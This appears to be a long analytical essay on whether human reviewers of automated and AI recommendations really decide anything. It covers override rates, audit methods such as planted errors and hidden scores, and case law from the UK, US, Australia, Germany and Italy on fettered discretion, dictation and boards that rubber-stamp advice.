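The Dutch authority's draft contains dozens of questions about staff, technology, process and governance. It insists that the document is "not a checklist", because some questions won't apply to every process. The authority published a final version in July 2025, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes as practical help for organizations. For the narrower question of whether a reviewer was able to decide anything, five criteria from the guidelines, the rulings and the draft matter most:

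- Authority: Can the reviewer change the result without suffering for it? In Poland, a trainer warned employment-service staff not to correct the software's profiles of jobseekers, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. They rarely corrected any.
- Information: Can she see and add facts that the software lacks? A system might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late when he had been at the dentist.
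- Competence: Could she make the decision herself, and does she roughly understand how the software reaches its answer? If one person can't know both subjects, the organization may need a team.
- Time: Does she have long enough for this kind of decision? The draft sets no minimum because the answer depends on the context.
- Timing: Does she take part while the result is still open? A teacher who draws her own conclusion from several facts about a pupil has more influence than one who receives the label "slacker" and has to confirm it.

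California's three conditions for human involvement cover the reviewer's authority, information and competence, but not how much time she has or when she reviews the decision. Even a reviewer who meets all three conditions and has enough time at the right stage may click "approve" without reading, because these factors establish only that she had the opportunity to decide. Showing that she used it requires evidence of what she does with actual recommendations.

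### What the override rate leaves out

The easiest evidence to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects. It depends on three things: the tool's error rate *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *c* (the share of wrong recommendations she corrects) and the share *f* of correct recommendations that she needlessly overturns:

override rate = *e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

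The first term counts useful overrides and the second counts harmful ones. An organization that records only their sum can't tell a good reviewer from a bad one, as four invented lenders with 100,000 files each show:

| Tool and reviewer | *e* | *c* | *f* | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, alert reviewer | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
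| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 5% | 4% | 0% | 200 | 4,800 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Poor tool, alert reviewer | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 4,500 | 500 | 475 | 5.0% |
| Poor tool, reviewer who overrides 5% of files at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 250 | 4,750 | 4,750 | 5.0% |

The first two lenders both report 200 overrides, but one makes no mistakes and the other makes 4,800. The last lender has a quota of token overrides, perhaps because a regulator became suspicious of its low rate. It now reports as many overrides as the third lender, but its officers still miss nearly every error and also wrongly change 4,750 correct decisions. A lender could avoid that damage by having its officers make trivial changes, such as reducing a £2,000 credit limit to £1,990, and counting each one as an override.

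Veale and colleagues give another reason not to require a minimum rate of disagreement. They argue that if people expect a tool to outperform its reviewers, routine disagreement would be arbitrary at best and harmful at worst, so such systems must always count as solely automated. This conclusion is too broad, because a reviewer can still have good reason to disagree occasionally. In the Dutch draft's example, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary payment look like fraud. A person can spot that typo even if the software judges most payments better than she does.

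The override rate is more useful when somebody has measured the tool's error rate separately. Officers catch an error only by overriding the recommendation, so the share of errors they catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and officers override 0.2% of its recommendations, they catch at most 4% of its errors.

To estimate *e*, experienced staff could decide a random sample of old files again without seeing the tool's answers. At twenty minutes each, 300 files would take 100 hours. A tool with a 5% error rate would produce about 15 errors in that sample, but one with a 0.2% error rate would probably produce one or none, too few for a reliable estimate. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Two experienced managers may disagree about whether a job applicant would lead a team well, so a manager's disagreement with the software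 doesn't prove the software was wrong.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the number of overrides as only a starting point for investigation. Its draft suggests several other tests but gives no results from organizations that have tried them, so the costs below are illustrations.

### Planting wrong recommendations

An organization can measure the catch rate directly by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and checking whether reviewers detect them. The Dutch draft calls this "mystery shopping" and includes misleading data as well as misleading outputs. The lender might take an application that its best officers would approve, mark it "decline" and put it in the ordinary queue.

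If an officer catches none of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence, because at a 6% rate she would miss all 50 with a probability of only 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The test also distinguishes the reviewers in the first two rows of the table, who have identical override rates. The alert reviewer in the first row would catch all 50 errors, while the inattentive one in the second row would catch about two. An officer who overrides at random would also stand out from the alert reviewer, since she would catch only two or three.

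Smaller tests show much less about each officer. If the lender spreads the 50 errors over ten officers, each sees five, and an officer who misses all five could still have a true catch rate of up to 45%. The lender would still learn a lot about the team from the combined results.

Reading 50 files properly takes nearly 17 hours of officers' time. Preparing them could take longer, because the errors have to look real. If a specialist needs two hours to construct each file, that adds 100 hours. The lender must also stop a planted refusal from reaching a real applicant. It could invent the applicants, but an officer who checks the credit bureau would find that they don't exist. If the lender alters the recommendations on real files, someone has to intercept the results and decide those applications properly, which delays the applicants' decisions.

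The 6% figure applies only to errors like the ones the lender planted, so the easiest way for a lender to cheat is to plant obvious ones. Its officers would spot an application that lists an annual income of £3 million and a job stacking shelves, but they might still miss the model's usual mistakes, such as treating three months of lost income after an operation as a sign of unreliability. The lender could also tell its staff which week the test will take place. An outside auditor can make both tricks harder by choosing the dates and basing the planted errors on decisions that applicants have successfully appealed.

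Officers who know that some files are fake may read all of them more carefully. That is good for applicants, but the catch rate may then overstate how carefully the same officers worked before the testing began. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. A lender could reduce this risk by not punishing individual officers for missing planted errors.

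### Hiding the recommendation

A planted error tests whether the reviewer notices mistakes. To find out how much the software influences her ordinary decisions, the lender can have her record an answer on a random share of files before the software's recommendation appears. The Dutch draft calls a version of this "cognitive forcing" and also suggests that reviewers regularly make some decisions entirely without the algorithm.

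Suppose officers agree with the software on 99.8% of files when they can see its answer. On 400 randomly chosen files where the answer is hidden, they agree with it 320 times, or 80%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Seeing the recommendation therefore changes about a fifth of their answers, or more if some of the changes cancel out. This comparison would mean little if the files weren't chosen at random, because the lender could hide the recommendation only on obvious cases where everybody agrees.

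A large change doesn't prove that the officers are careless. With a very accurate tool, an alert officer might reach the right answer on 90% of files alone and sensibly defer to the tool on most of the rest. If the lender's policy exists only to prevent mistakes, planted errors are the better test of her work. Hiding the recommendation matters more if the policy is meant to ensure that a person judges each applicant.

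At twenty minutes a file, the 400 decisions take about 133 hours. This adds almost no work for a lender whose officers already read every file. If officers spend ten seconds on each, the same files would normally take just over an hour, so the test adds work mainly for the organizations it is meant to catch. Applicants may also be harmed if officers make worse decisions without a good tool. To limit this harm, the lender can show the officer the recommendation after she records her first answer, let her revise it, and keep both answers for the comparison.

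A lender could game the test by leaving clues to the missing recommendation, such as by putting likely refusals at the bottom of the queue. Its officers may also work differently on the selected files. With no recommendation to accept, an officer has to read the documents, so the test shows what she can do on her own, but not whether she does it when a recommendation is already on the screen.

Fraud investigators pose a different problem, because a file's arrival suggests to them that the software found something wrong. The draft proposes adding files to their queue for randomly chosen people whom the algorithm didn't select. If investigators report fraud about as often in the random files as in the flagged ones, either the algorithm is useless or the investigators are reacting to a file's presence in the queue rather than to the evidence.

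### Time logs and interviews

Most office software can record when an officer opened a file, which documents she viewed and when she decided. Such logs cost little, and they can disprove a claim of careful review by showing, for example, that an officer approved a twenty-page application ten seconds after opening it. But if a file was open for twenty minutes, the log doesn't show whether the officer was reading it. A lender that knows the minimum review time an auditor will accept could disable the "approve" button for two minutes, and its officers could answer their email while they wait.

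The pattern of review times across cases is harder to fake than the average. If officers spend two minutes on both a simple renewal and a self-employed applicant with three sources of income, they probably aren't adjusting their work to the case. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests estimating how long a proper review takes by going through the process several times with the reviewers, using artificial data if necessary.

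Interviews can uncover pressures that the software doesn't record. The warning to Polish employment staff became known because an adviser told researchers about it. A log would have shown only that staff made few corrections. An interviewer could also give an officer a file she refused last week, with the score removed, and ask her why she refused it. The draft's training questions, such as which inputs matter most to the software and how its answer changes when one of them changes, are useful here too.

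Ten one-hour interviews take less than two days, but employers can choose their most thoughtful officers or rehearse the answers with them. The interviewer can reduce these risks by picking the officers at random, speaking to them without a manager present and comparing their accounts with the logs. An officer who says she always checks the payslips is less convincing if she opened them in only three of her last hundred files.

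### Required sign-off and the power to intervene

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human reviewers by their causal role. A person is "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without her contribution. She is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux consider these two arrangements different in kind, although an older scale of automation puts them on neighboring levels.

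The lender might require an officer to click before any loan goes out, which is a gate, or let the software lend automatically unless a supervisor stops the payment within an hour, which is a switch. It can prove either arrangement by showing how its system works, but neither proves that anyone exercised judgment.

No applicant would get a loan if the ten-second officer stayed at home, so she is causally necessary to every loan, even though the software determines who gets one. The supervisor's position is ambiguous for another reason. If she watches 1,000 payments carefully and correctly lets them all through, she leaves the same record as a supervisor who wasn't watching. Baum and Laux recognize that her attention made no causal difference to those payments. It matters because she would have stopped a faulty one. If none of the payments was faulty, past records can't show whether she would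 have done so, but planting an error can test it.

Baum and Laux think the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR naturally calls for a person to approve each decision, a requirement an employer could meet with a rubber stamp. The EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, so a well-prepared supervisor who can stop the system may protect people better. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the European guidelines and the Amsterdam appeal ruling already reject purely formal approval, so the two laws differ less in practice.

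A switch also has to work before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux distinguish oversight that can stop an individual decision from periodic review that can only improve later ones. An auditor who examines the lender's refusals every Friday can correct the model for next week, but she can't prevent Monday's refusal. If the lender holds all its decisions until the Friday audit, she can stop Monday's refusal even though she reviews it days later.

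A person's role can differ between decisions in the same process. If software rejects 990 of 1,000 applicants and a manager picks one of the ten finalists, she is a gate for the hire but has no role in the rejections by the software. An organization that describes her as "in the loop" should therefore say which decision it means.

Baum and Laux also distinguish people who form a judgment independently of a system from people whose thinking the system has shaped. In one example, a clinician has used an intensive-care warning system for so long that its predictions have changed her idea of which patients are in danger. Even when she overrides an alert, she draws partly on what she learned from the system. This complicates the test with hidden recommendations. A loan officer who has seen 100,000 credit scores may reproduce the software's answers, including its mistakes, even when the score is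 hidden. Her high rate of agreement would look like independent confirmation. If the lender still employs an officer of similar experience who has never used the software, it could compare the two.

The reviewer is often supposed to oversee the system as well as approve its decisions. Baum and Laux warn that combining these roles can create conflicts of interest and weaken her critical distance. Where a firm can't separate the roles, they suggest having people elsewhere in the organization review patterns across many decisions. At the lender, a team outside the lending department, without the officers' targets for loans per day, would choose the planted errors and select the files with hidden scores.

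## Officials who bind themselves to a rule, an order or a computer's output

Long before software produced recommendations, courts had to judge whether an official had really made a decision. When a statute gives an official discretion, meaning the power to choose between several lawful outcomes, administrative law generally requires her to make the choice personally. She may take advice, and the law may let her pass the power to a subordinate, but she can't leave the choice to someone with no legal authority to make it.

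These rules bind public bodies, so they don't cover the invented lender. Suppose instead that a statute lets a welfare official pay a hardship grant whenever she thinks it reasonable. Software scores each applicant's need from 0 to 100, and for two years she has refused everyone who scored below 60.

### Rules that officials make for themselves

An official fetters her discretion if she commits herself to a fixed rule and refuses to consider exceptions. The leading English case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, 1970). A 1966 statute allowed the Board of Trade to pay firms grants towards new industrial plant, usually 20% of the cost. The Board decided not to pay grants for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, so the rule could have cost it about £800,000 in grants.

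The company argued that the Board had no right to bind itself in this way. Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, disagreed. He said a ministry that has handled many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to call a rule, and he saw no objection to that if the ministry "is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It doesn't have to hold an oral hearing. The Board's officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen told them, so the company lost on this point.

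British Oxygen also wanted the Board to count its cylinders together as bulk spending, the opposite of what the equipment buyer with twelve orders wanted. Viscount Dilhorne rejected this because a large buyer would then get a grant for a cylinder that a small buyer had to pay for in full. He also doubted that officials should have to consider applications that their policy ruled out, though he thought people could still ask the Board to change the policy.

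Under Lord Reid's test, the welfare official may use a cutoff of 60 if she considers what applicants below it tell her. Suppose a man with a score of 52 writes that his landlord is about to evict him, which the software has no field for. She fetters her discretion if she replies only that his score is too low, but not if she considers the eviction and still refuses him.

But her applicants are in a weaker position than British Oxygen, which knew about the £25 rule and could argue against it. Someone who doesn't know that a score exists, or what went into it, can't tell which facts would be new.

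### Following another body's decision

An official acts under dictation if the law gives her a decision and she treats someone else's view as binding. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The Minister of Housing refused permission under a policy of not allowing mining on such land if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the policy gave the Minister of Agriculture a veto that the planning statute didn't. The Minister of Housing could still consult his colleague and give his opinion great weight.

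A 2005 dispute was closer to the case of the official with the score. The Audit Commission rated the overall performance of English councils, while another public body, the Commission for Social Care Inspection, gave stars for social services alone. Under the Audit Commission's rules, any council with zero stars was "weak" overall, so Ealing, a London borough that would otherwise have been "good", was downgraded. According to the trade magazine Community Care, a High Court judge ruled that the Audit Commission had failed to "apply its own mind" and that the downgrade was "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision". The judge referred to the gravel case, according to vLex's *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government*. Cirell and Bennett explained in *The CPAs Achilles heel* that the judge ruled this way because Parliament had given the job of rating councils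 to the Audit Commission and not to the social care inspectors.

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling three months later. Public Finance's *Ealing councils weak rating was lawful, Appeal Court rules* (2005) reports that the court found the policy "did not constitute any unlawful delegation". The Audit Commission had itself chosen what a zero-star rating would mean for a council, and the social care inspectors had their own statutory duty to assess social services. In an earlier case, *Regina v Secretary of State for the Environment ex parte North Tyneside*, the court had likewise allowed a minister to adopt the Registrar General's population estimates when calculating grants to councils.

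The welfare agency could use the same defense, arguing that it decided for itself that a score below 60 means refusal. The applicant could reasonably reply that the software's vendor has no statutory duty to assess anybody, and that a population estimate is one input to a grant formula, whereas a score for "need" comes close to answering the question the statute gave to the official. His case would be stronger if the vendor had chosen the cutoff and nobody at the agency could explain it. But the Ealing appeal makes dictation harder to establish than the phrase "following the computer" suggests.

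### Considering the evidence

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that set maximum prices for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony and an acting secretary heard the arguments. The agents claimed that the Secretary then signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and that he knew about the case only from talking to his staff. The order stated that he had given the whole record "careful consideration", and the lower court didn't let the agents try to prove otherwise.

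The Supreme Court let the challenge proceed. It refused to treat an official's own account of his procedure as conclusive, because "otherwise the statutory conditions could be set at naught by mere assertion". In effect, the same person had to consider the evidence and make the order. According to the ruling's syllabus, the order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary hadn't. If the law allowed the Secretary to delegate the job, the assistant would have to make the order as well.

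The Court summed this up as "the one who decides must hear". The person who signs must consider the evidence but doesn't have to sit through the testimony. Arguments can be in writing, and staff can sift and analyze the evidence. The same difficulty arises when a board approves papers that its staff prepared.

In 1938, the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court, which struck down the order for lack of a full hearing. When a later order was challenged, lawyers questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court ruled that he should never have been questioned this way. Courts don't question judges about how they reached a verdict, and the Court thought they owed officials similar respect. Under later cases, courts allow such questions mainly when there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper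 behavior.

The 1936 ruling would therefore help an applicant whose file the welfare official never opened, but the 1941 ruling would usually stop his lawyer from questioning the official about it. He would need other evidence, such as an access log showing that she viewed only the score. A court could use the log without probing her mind because it records only her actions. But he might not get the log, because US courts normally judge an agency on the record the agency compiled. *Morgan* also rested on a statutory right to a full hearing, which doesn't apply to many minor decisions.

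### What an applicant would have to prove

Fettering best fits the case of the official with the score, because an applicant may be able to prove it from his own correspondence, without knowing how the software works. He has to show that he told the official something relevant that the score left out, and that her decision gives no sign that she considered it.

To prove dictation, he would have to show that she treated the score as binding and persuade the court that the cutoff wasn't the agency's own policy. To prove that she ignored the evidence, he would have to find out what she read. Her two-year record of refusing everyone below 60 would support any of these claims but would not be enough to prove any of them, since a careful official might have read every file and found no reason to depart from the score.

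An agency that loses such a case can easily start stating in every refusal that the official has considered all the applicant's representations. Under *Morgan*, a court cannot treat that statement as conclusive, but someone still has to disprove it. An applicant who wins may still not get his grant, because courts usually send the decision back and the official can lawfully refuse him again after reading his letter.

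### A letter that wasn't a decision

An applicant can also lose because a court finds that nobody made a decision. In the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including roughly A$335,000 of interest for late payment. In November 2014, his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer with legal authority to cancel it discussed the matter with the man and his accountant, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters.

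The resulting letter, which bore a deputy commissioner's name, said the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer hadn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2015, the tax office demanded that he pay another $344,604.90 in interest within 14 days.

Two of the three judges accepted that, on a natural reading, the letter meant the payment would settle everything, but they still ruled against Pintarich. They reasoned that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed a more senior colleague had to approve such a large amount. The tax office was therefore free to consider the request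 afresh, and in 2016 it canceled only a small part of the interest.

The majority conceded that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. It noted that an agency would usually need evidence that its letter didn't reflect a real conclusion. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the tax office couldn't go back on a statement he had relied on. The court refused to hear either argument because he hadn't raised it at trial. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court declined to take the case. *'It is a bad look'* takes its title from a senior tax officer's description of the refusal to cancel the interest.

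Justice Kerr dissented. He would have considered whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would understand it as a decision. He thought the tax office couldn't have disowned a letter that the officer had dictated and signed without noticing a typing error, and he saw no difference when a computer produced the wrong text. He doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. He also pointed out that the bank might have lent money it otherwise wouldn't have.

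The majority's test benefited the tax office, though it sounds like a protection against automation. Under the test, an output that no person has thought about isn't a decision. Only the agency knew what its officer had been thinking, so only the agency could say later that he hadn't decided anything. An agency that sends thousands of automated letters could disown the expensive ones and honor the rest, provided its staff testified that they hadn't read the ones it disowned.

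It is less clear whether someone could appeal an automated refusal, because the agency might claim that it made no decision. The majority left room to reject that claim by distinguishing its ruling from earlier cases about the right to a review. In one of these, a local council had allowed one organization to hold a polo tournament on a beach. The court held that the council had also refused a rival's application for the same beach on the same day, although it hadn't considered that refusal separately.

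### Laws that let a computer decide

A legislature can prevent the *Pintarich* problem with a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of an official or agency. Kerr cited one in Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. The agency then has to stand by the output, and the citizen can appeal against it. But a deeming provision covers only decisions that the program has authority to make. Such a provision might not have helped Pintarich, since nobody had authorized a letter template to cancel interest.

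Deeming also means that the official is formally the decision-maker for outcomes she may never see, so citizens have somebody to hold responsible but the process gains no extra judgment. It is better than a ten-second click because the legislature has openly allowed the software to decide. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission Australian legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under a statute. It also says that Senate committees check whether a bill would let software make discretionary decisions, and whether it might fetter a discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". This applies the reasoning of *British Oxygen* while a law is being drafted, before anyone has received a refusal.

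Australia has been slower to adopt general rules. In July 2023, a Royal Commission found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, was unlawful, and recommended legislation on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarizes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, reports that in July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September, and her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the promised framework still doesn't exist.

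From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organizations to include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This could help an applicant discover that a score exists, which he needs to know before he can say what it failed to take into account, but it wouldn't oblige the official to listen to him.

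Germany has a stricter rule for discretionary decisions. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A computer can calculate a fee from a fixed table, for example, but can't decide alone whether a hardship grant is reasonable. Authorities that automate must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss, much as Lord Reid required officials to listen to anyone with something new to say.

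An official can avoid section 35a, like other rules triggered by full automation, by confirming each score with a click. But German courts can still annul a discretionary decision if the authority failed to exercise its discretion. The official's written reasons should also show what she took into account. Standard paragraphs could hide the lack of a real review, but a court could compare them with the file.

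In a December 2019 judgment about the algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted that public bodies could use algorithms even for discretionary decisions, on certain conditions. The people affected must be able to find out how the algorithm works, and it must not discriminate. The authority also may not rely on the algorithm exclusively, so a person must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it. The court drew this last requirement from Article 22 of the GDPR.

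For the hardship grant, the German rule is easier to enforce before the system goes into use, since a lawyer can usually see from the statute whether the official has a choice. But the German rule also forbids automating small discretionary decisions that software might make well, such as whether to allow an extra week for a late form. The Italian rule permits automating these if a person can intervene, but courts then have to deal with officials who could reject the software's answer and never do.

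### One complaint at a time

Courts generally presume that officials have followed the law unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption of regularity spares courts from re-examining every routine act, but it puts the burden of proof on the challenger, who knows less than the agency about what happened inside it. Pintarich invoked the presumption against the tax office when the office argued that its officer had never satisfied himself that the legal conditions for canceling interest were met. The majority didn't rule on the point because it had already found there was no decision.

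Courts also review a decision only when someone complains, so court review would leave many mistakes uncorrected, as appeals against insurers do. People who need a hardship grant are unlikely to have money for a lawyer, and cases can take years. Pintarich waited almost four years from the letter to the end of his last appeal, and the livestock agents were still in court in 1941 over prices from 1933.

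A challenge to a policy can affect many more people than a challenge to one decision. After Ealing's first victory, councils expected profound consequences for the whole rating system, because the court had rejected the rule itself and not just one council's result. But a court can strike down a policy only if it can identify one. The Audit Commission had an explicit rule about zero-star councils, whereas the welfare official may just have a habit of following the score. Her managers may never have written down a cutoff of 60, and a judge can't tell from one applicant's file that she has also refused everyone else who scored below 60.

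## Boards and agencies that approve what others have prepared

A judge who reviews one refusal may never learn that the official always follows the score. Such habits have come up more often in company law and tax law, because directors often sign documents that accountants, lawyers or a parent company have prepared. Whether a director made the decision herself can depend on whether she had the power to refuse, whether she considered the matter, or how often she accepts what she is given, and these tests can give different results for the same signature.

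### Directors who sign what their advisers drafted

The UK treats a company registered abroad as a UK tax resident if its "central management and control" is in the UK. Central management and control is usually where the board meets, so a taxpayer can try to keep a company out of UK tax by giving it foreign directors.

The Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called *Wood v Holden*, concerned a couple who were selling Birthdays, their chain of greetings card shops. Their accountants, Price Waterhouse, designed a structure to avoid a large capital gains tax bill. It included a dormant Dutch company, Eulalia, whose only director was a trust company owned by the bank ABN AMRO. Less than a week after ABN AMRO's appointment, two of its representatives signed a contract for Eulalia to buy just under half of the shares in the shops' holding company. The price was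 £23.7 million, which the seller lent to Eulalia without interest. The contract differed from Price Waterhouse's draft only in details such as addresses. Three months later, Eulalia sold the shares for about £30.8 million. The tax authority argued that ABN AMRO had simply done what it was told, and assessed the couple for about £12.3 million.

A specialist tribunal found no sign that ABN AMRO had considered whether £23.7 million was the right price. Nobody had recorded an explanation of the figure or asked for advice about it. The tribunal held that a real decision requires "some minimum level of information" and that ABN AMRO had only completed the formalities.

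The High Court disagreed, and the Court of Appeal upheld its ruling. Lord Justice Chadwick reasoned that ABN AMRO's representatives had signed the contract, so they must have decided to sign it. He distinguished outsiders who propose, advise or influence from those who dictate, and found no evidence that Price Waterhouse had dictated anything. He thought a major bank was unlikely to take orders from a client's accountants, and that badly informed directors could still make a decision. Another judge added that ABN AMRO had every incentive to agree but "had the right to refuse if it wished". The one exception was for directors who sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are". The House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal, according to Accountancy Age's *Taxman hit by Dutch residency blow*.

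The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016). Four companies registered in the UK, the Bahamas and Samoa had profited from trading Australian shares. The main director of three of them was Peter Borgas, who ran a corporate services business in Neuchâtel, Switzerland. Borgas testified that he made all the commercial judgments himself. The trial judge found that this was untrue and that Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, had made every important decision. Nothing happened in Neuchâtel "but the generation of pieces of paper". The fourth company, in Samoa, also lent money. Its directors worked for a local service firm, always followed Gould's instructions and knew nothing about the borrowers.

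The companies argued that a board decides whenever it formally adopts an instruction, even without thinking about it. They said any other test would make a company's tax bill depend on its directors' state of mind. The court replied that directors already have a legal duty to inform themselves, and that judges can tell without particular difficulty whether they did. It saw no reason to treat an outsider who usurps a board's power differently when the board meets to formally adopt his decisions than when it never meets.

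The court drew the line using *Esquire Nominees*, an Australian case from the 1970s. Directors on Norfolk Island had carried out a tax scheme that accountants in Australia had planned in detail. The directors had still made the decisions, because they accepted that the scheme was in their beneficiaries' interest and would have refused to do anything they thought "improper or inadvisable". So a board makes a decision if it considers a proposal and would reject a bad one, but not if it would sign whatever it was given. The High Court of Australia thought *Wood v Holden* was probably consistent with this, but said the English ruling should not be followed if the judges had meant to accept directors who never actively considered the proposal.

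The two companies also had different amounts to decide. Eulalia existed for one purchase and one sale, and the terms gave it little reason to refuse, whereas Gould's companies traded for years. The lender's credit officer is closer to Gould's directors, since each applicant requires a new judgment. But even if she spends only ten seconds on a file, she would probably pass the English test, because she knows she is approving a loan and can refuse. Cigna's doctors might pass it too, since even those who signed in batches knew they were signing denials. The result under the Australian test depends on whether the officer would reject a bad recommendation, which the lender could find out by planting some.

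### A private company's advice to a public agency

In a recent case about a public agency, the US Supreme Court accepted that it was enough for the agency to have kept the power to decide. A 1934 statute directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make communications services available to everyone at reasonable charges. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund for this purpose. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), runs the fund and projects how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses those projections to set the payments.

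In the US Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers’ Research et al* (2025), the challengers argued that the FCC had given its power to USAC. If an agency approves whatever figures a company sends it, the company in effect sets the charge, even though the agency's name is on the order. The Court rejected the challengers' argument by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court held that the FCC kept all the decision-making authority and relied on USAC "only for non-binding advice". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the Court wasn't willing to examine whether the FCC was a rubber stamp in practice.

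The challengers also objected to an earlier transfer of power, from Congress to the FCC, and Justice Gorsuch's dissent was mainly about that one. A lower court had held that the two transfers together made the scheme unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court rejected that theory as well.

The majority's approach suits the constitutional question of whether an agency may use this kind of private help. An agency might accept nearly every projection because the projections are good, and a court could find out otherwise only by examining how officials think. But the same approach would make a delegation limit almost useless. The lender's officer has full authority over every loan, and a lender can give her that authority without giving her time to use it.

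### Advice that a board is accustomed to follow

Part 10 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, *A company's directors*, defines a shadow director as someone whose directions or instructions a company's board is "accustomed to act" on. This definition applies regardless of the board's powers or what its members think. Some of a director's legal responsibilities can then apply to someone who controls a company without joining its board. The Act exempts advice given "in a professional capacity", such as a solicitor's, as well as guidance from government ministers and, for some purposes, a parent company's instructions to its subsidiary.

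The leading case, *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000), usually spelled *Deverell*, was about disqualifying people from running companies. The trial judge had thought that a shadow director must have a board that does what he tells it and exercises no substantial judgment of its own, according to Vistra's *The Deverell case*. The Court of Appeal widened the test in several ways:

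- Advice can count as a direction or instruction, unless the person gives it as a professional.
- The name that the parties gave to the communication is only one factor.
- The board may have considered the advice carefully before following it.
- The board may have made its own decisions whenever the person gave no advice.

The third point separates this test from the one in *Bywater*. A board that thinks hard about an outsider's advice has made its own decision, but if it usually follows that advice, the outsider may also be a shadow director. TaxationWeb's *Company residence central management and control* asks whether *Wood v Holden* impliedly overturned *Deverell*. The two seem compatible, because a tax court has to decide where a company's decisions came from, while company law can hold both the directors and their adviser responsible. The professional exemption would also have covered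 the Woods' accountants.

Witney cautions that it is quite hard to become a shadow director, since a board has to follow the person's instructions regularly. Software can't become one because the definition covers only persons. But a test based on regular compliance suits AI recommendations well, since the lender's system stores every recommendation next to the final result. A drafter who copied the test would have to drop the exemption for professional advice, or the scoring model's vendor could describe each score as professional credit advice.

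### Contracts that head office signs unchanged

The OECD Model Tax Convention's rule on agents is an even closer parallel to the lender's case. An agent who makes contracts for a foreign company can give it a permanent establishment, the presence that lets a country tax its profits. Before 2017, this applied only if the agent had authority to conclude the contracts and habitually used it. A company could therefore avoid having a permanent establishment by letting its local agent negotiate everything and having head office sign. The OECD's *Additional Guidance on the Attribution of Profits to Permanent Establishments* (2018) explains that companies used agents who did "not formally conclude contracts" to avoid tax in countries where they had a substantial economic presence.

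Article 5(5) now also covers an agent who "habitually plays the principal role leading to the conclusion of contracts", if the company "routinely" concludes those contracts "without material modification". Suppose an Irish software company has a salesman in Madrid who finds customers, settles the price and emails each contract to Dublin, where a manager signs it. Spain can now treat him as a permanent establishment, even if the manager reads every contract before signing it unchanged. It could not do so under the old wording, because he had no authority to sign. Mondaq's *OECD Issues Proposed Changes To Permanent Establishment Provisions Under Model Tax Convention* notes an exception for intermediaries who do this work as part of an independent business.

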